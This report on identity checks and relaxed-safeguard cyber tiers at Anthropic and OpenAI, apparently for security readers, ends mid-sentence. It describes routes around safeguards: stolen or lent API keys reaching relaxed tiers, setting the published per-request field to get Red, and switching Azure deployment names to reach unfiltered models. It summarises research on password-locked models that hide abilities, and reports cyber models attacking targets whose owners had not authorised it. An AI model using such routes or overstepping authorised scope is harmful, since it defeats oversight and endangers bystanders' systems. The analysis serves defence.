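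In Veriff's *Identity Fraud Report 2027*, 3.7% of verification attempts in 2026 were potentially fraudulent, and 31% of fraudulent documents had started as genuine IDs. Of the IDs that Veriff declined, 62% turned up again at the same business within an hour, so blocking repeated attempts is probably about as important as catching the first one.

All these companies benefit if customers worry about fraud, and their figures cover only the fraud they detected. Much of their business comes from banks and similar firms, whose attackers mostly want money. An intelligence agency that wants an AI model for hacking would send far fewer applications and could spend much more on each. The figures do show that fake documents and faces are routine and cheap enough to use at scale, but they don't measure how many fraudulent applicants have got into Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes.

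### Honest documents, dishonest applicants

The simplest way around an identity check is to have a real person pass it. A friend or a paid stranger shows a genuine passport, takes a genuine selfie and hands over the account. Better deepfake detection can't prevent this. A company can do something similar by having a respectable director take the check while someone else directs the work. Anthropic's requirement that small testing firms be at least a year old makes front companies slower to set up, but a buyer could acquire an older one.

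Criminals can also take over an account after its owner has passed the identity check. Africa Business' *From ‘Selfies to Signals’* (2026) reported data from the identity company Smile ID showing that fraud attempts were five times as common at authentication as at onboarding. The figure covers only Smile ID's customers, but stealing a verified account can be easier than getting one verified.

Anthropic relies on customers' promises for most of the security controls it lists. Its software can reject a long-lived API key in a relaxed workspace, but it can't easily tell whether an employer ran a background check or whether a laptop has malware protection. An organisation with poor security might honestly believe that it meets the requirements.

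OpenAI's enterprise terms add legal pressure by making false or outdated answers a material breach of contract. Most customers must also cover the cost of third-party claims that arise from forbidden use of their credentials. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. These terms give an established company a strong reason to answer carefully, but a front company with no assets can ignore them.

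An applicant who passes the checks honestly may still become dangerous later. A tester might get into debt, or a firm might change owners. OpenAI requires enterprise customers to report material changes to their answers, but this doesn't help if the customer has become dishonest. Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it depends on monitoring to notice that activity. Repeating the checks every year would catch an expired certificate or a new owner, but probably not a change in intentions.

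The provider can make mistakes too. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again.

### Fairness, privacy and gatekeeping

These checks can exclude people who do valuable defensive work. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red as individuals, however good their record. A one-person company might qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit in the company's name. Without one, or another accepted proof, the company would need a second certified tester.

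Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, but OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI is restricting access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions. A researcher in a restricted jurisdiction may be protecting a local hospital from the same attackers that worry OpenAI. Some document rules also seem stricter than necessary. NIST rates a mobile driver's licence as superior evidence when the checker validates its digital signature, yet Anthropic doesn't accept one.

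Other researchers don't want to share images of their passport and face. Some publish exploit work under pseudonyms and could be at risk if a leak connected it to their legal names. Persona has been controversial because one of its backers is Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, which has also invested in Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after users objected. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page gives no specific period for keeping the data.

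Anthropic replies that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and that its own staff look at them only when necessary, such as for an appeal. It also says that it doesn't train models on the data and that its contracts limit what Persona can do with it. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that when Anthropic extended ID checks to some ordinary accounts in summer 2026, a spokesperson said they would affect a small subset of flagged users and give them a way to appeal instead of losing their accounts. These assurances address misuse by the companies but are less comforting to someone worried about a breach or a court order.

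Critics also object to private companies deciding who may use the best defensive tools. In April, about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that objective criteria and increasingly automated identity checks would let it avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets to defend themselves.

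OpenAI's practice doesn't fully match this argument. An applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is hardly an objective criterion, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In the forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member approved in April describes moving to a new account on OpenAI's advice, completing Persona's check and still being refused. This is one person's report, and there may have been a good reason for the refusal, but OpenAI's rules give applicants in this position little chance of finding out what it was.

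Anthropic started with a much smaller group, but it now opens Defense Access to individuals and publishes more of what it wants to see from applicants. It points out that most secure software development doesn't need a relaxed tier. That helps ordinary developers more than it helps an independent researcher whose exploit work the default tier blocks.

As partial remedies, NIST recommends using trained referees to help people who can't pass the usual checks, and letting other verified people vouch for an applicant. A provider could let established researchers vouch for a newcomer in the same way. Criminals might exploit this, but the provider could hold the people who vouched for them responsible.

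### Know-your-customer rules

US law does not clearly require AI providers to run these checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the rule would also require these companies to determine whether foreign entities were using US data centres to train AI models. The proposal was aimed at companies that rent out computing, so it might not apply to a company that only answers prompts. Its current status is unclear.

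On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

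On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Meanwhile, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). An ordinary identity check might not have been enough, because a driver's licence doesn't normally establish its holder's citizenship.

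The legal basis for the order is in dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had previously held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. At the end of June, a bill to let the department control remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, was still before Congress, and one of Anthropic's customers had sued to overturn the order. A separate executive order that month created a voluntary government review of advanced models before release and expressly imposed no licensing requirement. None of these 2026 measures created a general duty to verify AI customers. But AI companies have a reason to collect their users' nationalities in advance, because a company that already knows them could comply with a similar order without shutting everyone out.

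## How an approved tier changes what happens to a request

When a program from an approved penetration-testing firm requests an exploit, the provider's servers have to determine from the request itself which safeguards apply, because nobody reviews the firm's documents again. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their server code, but their setup guides make the main steps fairly clear.

### From the key to the answer

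Suppose the firm has access to Daybreak Red and wants GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, to write the mail-server exploit. Its program sends a request roughly like this:

```
POST /v1/responses
Authorization: Bearer sk-...

{
  "model": "gpt-5.6-cyber",
  "access_programs": { "cyber": "daybreak_red" },
  "input": "Write an exploit for ..."
}
```

The server first looks up the key. Each key belongs to one organisation and one project, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains, so the lookup identifies both. The server can then check that OpenAI has approved the organisation for Red and that an owner of the organisation has turned Red on for this project, both of which are required. Someone who owns only the project can't turn Red on.

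The request body must also name the model and tier the caller wants. The caller has to set both correctly, because selecting Red doesn't change the model and naming a Cyber model doesn't grant access to it.

If everything matches, the request goes ahead under the relaxed policy. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide describes two ways it can still fail. Software around the model may block the request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. Or the model may receive the request and decline to help.

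The provider then usually keeps a record of the exchange. Anthropic requires this of everyone in its cyber programme, except organisations with an existing retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval. A project that uses zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber also needs an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

On the shorter path through Anthropic's API, the caller's credential identifies a workspace, and the tier an administrator has assigned to that workspace determines the cyber safeguards. Red Team Access and Specialized Access require firms to turn off API keys, so their programs need another credential, such as a short-lived access token. Defense Access still accepts API keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. Anthropic's guide doesn't describe any setting that the caller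 must add to each request.

These lookups don't always reflect a change immediately. OpenAI tells administrators to allow about 15 minutes after they change a project's Daybreak setting. If switching a tier off takes as long as switching it on, someone with a stolen key could keep using the tier for about 15 minutes after an administrator switches it off.

### The tiers in December 2026

Anthropic's programme had one level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company split it into three. The first table compares them with OpenAI's two.

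| Tier | Work it covers | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Claude Mythos from 5.1, Opus from 5.5 and Sonnet from 5.5 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, attack tools and exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The same |
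| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Mainly GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | General models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red with separate approval | The same, with the newest cyber model | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

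Anthropic's tiers cover the same models and differ in what the customer may do with them. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models they relax, so a customer with Blue can get an exploit from one model and a refusal from a newer one. OpenAI gives the current rules by model:

| OpenAI model | Default tier | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
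| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Under the exception in the second row, an employee with Blue gets reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra if the employer has Red approval, while an independent researcher with Blue gets standard safeguards. This may change soon, because OpenAI has been extending Astra access through Blue to more organisations and individuals, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (2026).

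Some activities remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI prohibits breaking into systems with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given.

A classifier can enforce some of these rules much more easily than others. The code of a program that floods a website shows its purpose. But a ban on *stated* malice misses a ransomware gang that asks for a working exploit without mentioning the ransom. A system owner's agreement to a test is usually in a contract that the model doesn't have access to.

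The tiers are also limited by subject, which restricts what someone can do with a stolen credential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Someone who gets into a firm's Daybreak project will see fewer refusals about exploits, but OpenAI's other safeguards still apply.

### Filters, trained refusals and separate models

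"Reduced refusals" could mean that the provider has loosened a classifier, trained the model differently, or both. Loosening the classifier alone achieves little if the model itself still refuses.

OpenAI measured this in August for *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It gave several models requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together, getting around login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine. It then counted how often each model did what the request asked:

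| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol would complete three out of 200 such requests with the filters on and four with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model and trained to refuse less, would complete 190. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when the user asked for a tool to decrypt Chrome's cookies on a Mac without triggering the system's permission prompts.

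Blue may still be useful despite these figures, because OpenAI designed the test to demonstrate what Red adds and chose requests that the ordinary model was likely to refuse. An example from May suggests that Blue's forerunner made a difference on more routine work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. On the default tier, the user got either a warning that the system had flagged the chat or an offer of safer help, such as a program to detect vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked against it.

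How much filtering Blue now removes is not entirely clear. In August, OpenAI wrote that Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level filters on cyber requests. But in its newer troubleshooting guide, OpenAI warns that approved customers may still encounter system-level blocks, especially when a request looks high-risk or ambiguous. OpenAI may have kept some filters all along or added some back.

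OpenAI's model names also reflect the difference between loosening safeguards and training a new model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists a model name that points by default to GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. The corresponding name in *Daybreak Red* points to GPT-5.6 Cyber.

A separate model gives the provider more control over who can get the permissive behaviour. Someone who gets past GPT-5.6 Sol's filters still faces the model's trained refusals, and can't reach GPT-5.6 Cyber from an unapproved account. OpenAI can also restrict one cyber model more tightly than another, as it does with GPT-6 Cyber. The drawback is that the provider has to train, test and eventually replace another model. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after announcing the preview, and the few customers who still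 have it will need to move to another model.

Training can also change what a model can do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber, however, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, though it did worse on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, probably because its reports were sometimes too short. Someone who steals Red access may therefore get better help as well as fewer refusals.

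Anthropic doesn't say how much its tiers rely on classifiers and how much on training. It says it adjusts the safeguards on the same Claude models according to the customer's tier, and warns that approved users may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks while it tries to reduce mistakes. Without a test like OpenAI's, outsiders can't tell how much more Red Team Access permits than Defense Access in practice.

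Cloud customers may control the filters through a *deployment*, a named copy of a model that the customer sets up. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service let customers choose how severe violent, sexual or hateful content had to be before a filter blocked it. Turning the filters off required Microsoft's approval. An administrator attached each filter setting to a deployment, so everyone who called that deployment got the same setting. But an Azure API key worked for every deployment in the same resource, the container that held them. A program with a key for a filtered deployment could therefore call an unfiltered one in the same resource by changing the deployment name in the request.

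### The per-request switch

When OpenAI introduced its early cyber safeguards for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, an account that triggered them could lose access to the model until its owner joined Trusted Access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the company planned to move most checks from the account to the individual request. Customers who have joined Trusted Access can now also choose a tier for each request.

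Approval alone does not change how a customer's requests are handled. An administrator must first enable Daybreak for a project, or for particular users in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The caller then sets access_programs.cyber to "daybreak_blue" to request Blue's reduced refusals, "daybreak_red" to access the cyber models, or "standard" to keep the normal safeguards. In the Codex app, a switch that is off by default serves the same purpose.

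If a request omits the setting, OpenAI applies standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Terra and later models. On earlier models, the request gets the highest Daybreak tier available to it. A script that calls GPT-5.6 Sol from an enabled project can therefore get relaxed safeguards even if its author doesn't know about Daybreak.

Customers can also choose a tier without using this setting. On Amazon Bedrock, Daybreak Blue has its own model name, so customers get the tier by choosing that model. Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older APIs, always uses standard safeguards for GPT-6.1 Terra. A company can therefore get different answers to the same prompt depending on how its programs connect.

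The newer default is a sensible protection against accidents. An engineer might use the same project to test exploits and to summarise meeting notes. Summarising notes doesn't require a model with relaxed cyber safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that such models carry extra risks from mistakes by the model as well as misuse by people. If an agent summarising the notes tries to attack a server, it is better for the ordinary safeguards to be on. Anthropic's Team plan offers less protection of this kind because Defense Access turns on automatically for every user.

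The switch doesn't stop a thief who has stolen a key from a project with Red enabled. OpenAI documents the setting publicly because customers need to know how to use it, so the thief can look it up, add the same line to a request, and get Red.

A leaked key might let outsiders send 1,000 requests, five of them malicious. If the other 995 come from people who only want cheap help with homework or marketing copy, those people have no reason to change the setting and will get standard safeguards. The senders of the five malicious requests will choose Red. The switch then keeps 99.5% of the outsiders' requests out of the relaxed tier, but the expected harm is the same as without it because those requests were harmless anyway.

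It may still make the thief easier to notice. If a project's users normally request Blue and requests for Red suddenly appear, the provider can investigate the change. This won't help much if the project's real owners regularly request Red.

### Locks inside the model

The policies described so far mostly depend on software around the model. A provider can also train the model itself to treat users differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model also applies stricter rules on some subjects when OpenAI knows or predicts a user is under 18.

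Both of these make the model stricter for certain people. Researchers have also trained models to be more helpful to people who supply a secret. This could be useful for a model whose files leave the developer's servers, because there may be no server to check the user's account.

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into public and privileged parts and trains the model to answer privileged questions only when the prompt includes a secret key. Without the key, the model is meant to refuse those questions and answer all others normally. In tests on two kinds of privileged knowledge, the training controlled access effectively and preserved the model's general usefulness.

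In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied a similar mechanism for a different reason, which was to learn whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model was hiding. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the hidden abilities fully without the password. It could even unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

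Someone who has a locked model's files can retrain the model and may never need the password. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to release the model publicly. The lock is more useful while the provider keeps the files and doesn't let untrusted users retrain the model.

A shared password is a bearer credential that is in some ways worse than an API key. A provider can cancel a leaked key by changing a database entry, but changing a password that the model learned in training requires retraining the model. And if 75 testers share a password, the provider can't tell from its use in a prompt which of them leaked it.

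The provider could instead teach the model a separate password for each customer, but it would then have to retrain the model whenever a customer joined or left. A more practical design would keep the model's password on the provider's servers. The server would authenticate the account, remove any copy of the password from the user's text, and then add the password only if the customer is approved. Customers could never leak the password, but they could still leak the credential that makes the server add it.

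### Every holder of the credential gets the tier

In OpenAI's example from May, after asking for the React exploit, the user asked the model to test it by running a harmless command on a live server at a given address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and suggested ways to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the address and tried it successfully on a local test server.

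The user's message contained no evidence that the owner of the live server had agreed to the test. GPT-5.5-Cyber did not refuse because OpenAI had trained it to be more permissive and expected only approved customers to use it. In effect, access to the model took the place of evidence about the target. This is convenient for an honest tester with a signed contract, and probably necessary, since few testers want to upload the contract with every command, but it is dangerous when somebody else is using the tester's key.

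OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were easy to break into. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked an unauthorised target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added deployment safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

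This training makes an agent much less likely to stray into a bystander's system. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the goal as staying within "the scope that researchers set", and anyone who holds the key can claim to be the researcher. A criminal could list a hospital's network as the authorised target, and a model that follows scope instructions perfectly might then attack the hospital while avoiding systems outside that network.

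By default, the GPT-6 Cyber API accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, a defence that doesn't depend on a criminal's honesty. OpenAI's guides don't list this requirement for the rest of Daybreak, so a program with a working key from a Red project can generally request GPT-5.6 Cyber from anywhere OpenAI allows.

A stranger who copies such a key gets the same organisation, project and tier as the tester who created it.

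## How API keys leak and get shared

An API key is a bearer credential, so it identifies the account to bill but not who is using the key, on which machine or with whose permission. A request also comes from a network address and usually includes the name of the software that sent it, but the sender can fake that name and use a rented server to hide their own address.

API keys reach outsiders by accident, through theft, or because their owners share them, and cancelling the key works better in some of these cases than in others. An engineer who publishes a key by mistake will usually be glad to cancel it. Malware that took a key from a laptop can take the replacement too, until somebody removes it. A manager who lent a key to a contractor will probably lend the new one as well, because the contractor still has work to do.

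### Keys in code repositories

A developer who wants to try a model often pastes a key straight into a program. If the developer then uploads the program to a public site such as GitHub, anyone can copy the key. Deleting the key from the program later doesn't help much, because the repository normally keeps old versions.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in public GitHub commits made in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 of them were keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. The total also includes keys for services that supply models with search results or stored data, so not all of these secrets give access to a model.

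GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed secrets, doesn't have a complete count of them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), discussing the company's 2025 figures, notes that such totals depend on what a detector recognises and how it handles duplicates. A detected key also may not have worked. Some of the 81% increase may reflect better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services.

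GitGuardian tested the 24,008 unique secrets it found in one kind of file, which connects models to outside tools, and 2,117 (8.8%) worked. If the same share of the AI-service secrets worked, about 112,000 would be live, though the two groups may well differ. GitGuardian also retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Coding agents made the problem worse for a while. In 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to roughly the human level.

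Private repositories contain secrets more often than public ones, probably because developers are less careful when they think only colleagues will see their code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded happened entirely outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. These leaks matter for a relaxed tier even if no criminal sees them. A provider may have approved a team of ten, but if one member pastes the key into a company-wide channel, hundreds of colleagues can use the tier.

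### Keys inside apps and web pages

A developer who builds a key into an app gives a copy to everyone who installs it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, looked for such keys in 444 free iPhone apps with AI features. They routed each phone's traffic through a computer that could decrypt it, sent the app a test prompt and recorded the request. They then resent the request from the computer with a different, harmless message. If a model answered, an outsider could have used the app's access in the same way.

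This worked for 282 of the 444 apps, but only 54 revealed a model provider's key in plain text. Another 136 used a token for the developer's own server, which passed requests on to the model. The remaining 92 had a server that accepted requests with no credential.

Those 92 developers had followed the usual advice to keep the key on a server, and the key never leaked, but anyone who learned the server's address could use the model through it. Replacing the key would not help, because the server would use the new one. If a security firm ran a server like this in a project with relaxed safeguards, any stranger who found it would get the relaxed tier, and all the requests would reach the provider from the firm's own machine.

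Gao and colleagues notified the developers and tested the apps again 90 days later. Seventy-eight apps rejected the recorded requests and 66 still answered them. The rest were unreachable, limited the number of requests or returned errors. The paper's abstract describes all the apps outside the 78 as still exploitable, but its detailed results support that only for the 66. Some of these developers used tokens with an expiry date but set it much too late, in one case 100 years ahead.

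Android apps have similar problems. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) manually examined 181 apps and bypassed at least one restriction on the model in 127 of them, such as a cap on questions or a rule allowing only questions about travel. Their automated tool then produced working attacks on 120 of 2,950 apps. The much lower rate probably reflects both a broader set of apps and the tool's limits.

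Exposed model keys seem to be much rarer on ordinary websites. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the front pages of about 10 million sites and checked candidate keys with the companies that issued them. They found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, of which 181 worked. The count is a minimum because the search skipped other pages and could miss keys that a page assembles from pieces.

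A scan of the developers' source code would have missed many of the exposed credentials. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% were in files that build tools had assembled for publication, sometimes copying in a key from the developer's private settings. A company therefore needs to check the files it publishes as well as its source code.

Demir and colleagues also emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of exposed credentials for all services had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Many owners had taken the key off the page without cancelling it, so any copies strangers had already made would still work.

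### Keys in logs

Programmers often print a program's settings to the screen while debugging, and the settings may include a key. The output may also go into a log file that many colleagues can read. Keys can also leak through AI agents, because the software that runs an agent often copies a program's printed output into the text the model reads. Someone who can talk to the agent may then be able to get the key by asking for it.

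In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied packages of instructions and code that give agents new abilities. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 packages on a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones in isolation with fake credentials. They found that 520 packages, or 3.1%, leaked credentials. Printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities. The study covers passwords and keys of every kind, so it doesn't show how often model keys in particular leak.

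It also shows why removing a key from the original program isn't enough. Developers had deleted credentials from 107 repositories, but more than 50 copies made by other people still contained them. The developers could not edit those copies, though they could still cancel the keys.

### How soon strangers try a leaked key

The owner of a leaked key may have very little time to cancel it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which a security researcher set up web servers with decoy AWS credentials that triggered an alert when used. Automated visitors took about 52 sets of credentials over six days. Twice, the thief tried to run a model on Amazon Bedrock ten seconds after taking a credential.

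The visitors looked for AI keys by requesting files with names such as ".env.openai" and ".claude.json", and disguised themselves as AI companies' web crawlers. But they chose Bedrock's cheapest model, so they may only have been testing whether the credentials worked, perhaps to resell them. The researcher couldn't tell whether one person or several were behind the visits.

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment by Entro, a security company. Its researchers created working AWS keys with tightly limited permissions and posted them on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. Some intruders checked how much the account spent or which models it offered before trying to run one.

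The ten-second and 17-minute figures are compatible because they start from different moments. Entro measured from when it published a key, so its figure includes the time someone took to find the key. Both experiments were small and used AWS credentials instead of keys issued by OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a firm that checks for leaked keys nightly would have been too late in either case. GitHub and some cloud providers scan for leaked credentials automatically, and the cloud providers can disable what they find without waiting for the owner.

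### Keys taken by malware

An *infostealer* is malware that copies saved passwords, keys and browser data from a computer. Okta, which sells login systems, analysed a batch of infostealer logs that criminals released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The logs came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched them for the known formats of keys and tokens and checked how many were still usable.

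Okta found only 24 working API keys, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. *Session tokens*, which a browser stores after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page, were much more common. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, about 7%, and 164 had not expired by the day of the release.

A thief who copies a session token into another browser can often continue the victim's session without a password or second factor. This is a weakness in the strict login rules for relaxed tiers. Even if an approved tester logs in with a hardware key, the browser then stores a token that malware can steal. If the tester is an administrator, the thief might be able to create new API keys.

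Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google tokens, which appeared on 4,144 machines and work across all of Google's services. Many of the people using those machines may never have used Gemini. However, the free batch may understate the danger, because criminals give logs away to attract paying customers and have good reason to keep the most valuable ones for sale.

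Most owners of these machines were probably ordinary consumers with no API keys to steal. One had downloaded an infected copy of a computer game. Machines used for software development contain many more secrets. GitGuardian examined data from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through JavaScript packages, and found 33,185 different secrets of all kinds on 6,943 infected machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an owner who deletes one copy may miss the others. 59% of the machines were servers that teams share to build and test software. An approved security firm's computers are probably more like these machines than like a consumer's laptop.

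Victims may not notice until the bill arrives. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Okta also reports that one stolen key cost an AI testing organisation $600,000. A spending cap would have limited these losses, but it does little to prevent misuse of a relaxed tier, since a single exploit may cost only a few dollars to produce.

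### Keys lent to colleagues and contractors

People also share credentials on purpose, usually to get their work done. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where privacy rules often require staff to have personal logins and keep their passwords secret. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked 299 medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a login, and 220 (73.6%) said yes. Those who said how many logins they had received reported an average of 4.75.

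Many respondents had needed the medical records for their work but had no account or too few permissions. Among interns, 83% cited the lack of an account as a reason and 69% cited insufficient permissions. Students can change departments every week, while registering a new user can take much longer. Only 10% of nurses cited the lack of an account. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses have more narrowly defined duties, which makes it easier to give them the right permissions in advance.

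The survey can't establish how common sharing is in hospitals generally. It was in Hebrew, and the researchers recruited colleagues and members of Facebook groups. Only 12% of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the invitation answered. Even if nobody else had ever received a login, the 220 who had would be about 9% of those who saw it. The question also covered people's whole careers, so a senior doctor could have been describing something that happened during training.

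People may hide login sharing when asked directly. In hospital interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing their logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Staff said people did it because they lacked time or a free computer.

Security firms have similar pressures. Suppose a contractor has to start a penetration test on Monday and nobody has set up an account in the relaxed workspace. A colleague may lend the contractor a key because it will work immediately and the contractor is doing approved work. The contractor can then keep a copy after the job ends, and malware can steal the key from the contractor's machines as well as the colleague's.

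Stricter logins may not stop people from sharing credentials. Hassidim and colleagues warn that hospital staff might leave smart cards out for each other, just as they share passwords. They recommend letting staff take a single urgent action with extra permissions while the system notifies a supervisor. A security firm could adapt this by giving a new contractor temporary access immediately and asking a manager to review it the same day.

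Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for an outside contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

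Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor and had no sign that its own systems were affected. The account came from an anonymous source and was supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity work. The reports don't specify whether the credential was an API key or a login. But since the credential's holder belonged to the group, the case looks more like voluntary sharing than theft, and neither malware protection nor a search for leaked keys would have prevented it.

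David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it was bound to happen" and that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 or so approved companies.

### Small risks across many keys

A simple calculation supports Lindner's point. Suppose an organisation has *n* keys, and each has a probability *p* of becoming exposed during a year. The chance that a particular key stays safe is 1 − p. If the keys are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one exposure is

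```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With 200 keys and a yearly risk of 2% each, this is about 98%. The 2% is only illustrative, since no published study measures the rate for keys to relaxed tiers. The table shows how the answer changes with other values:

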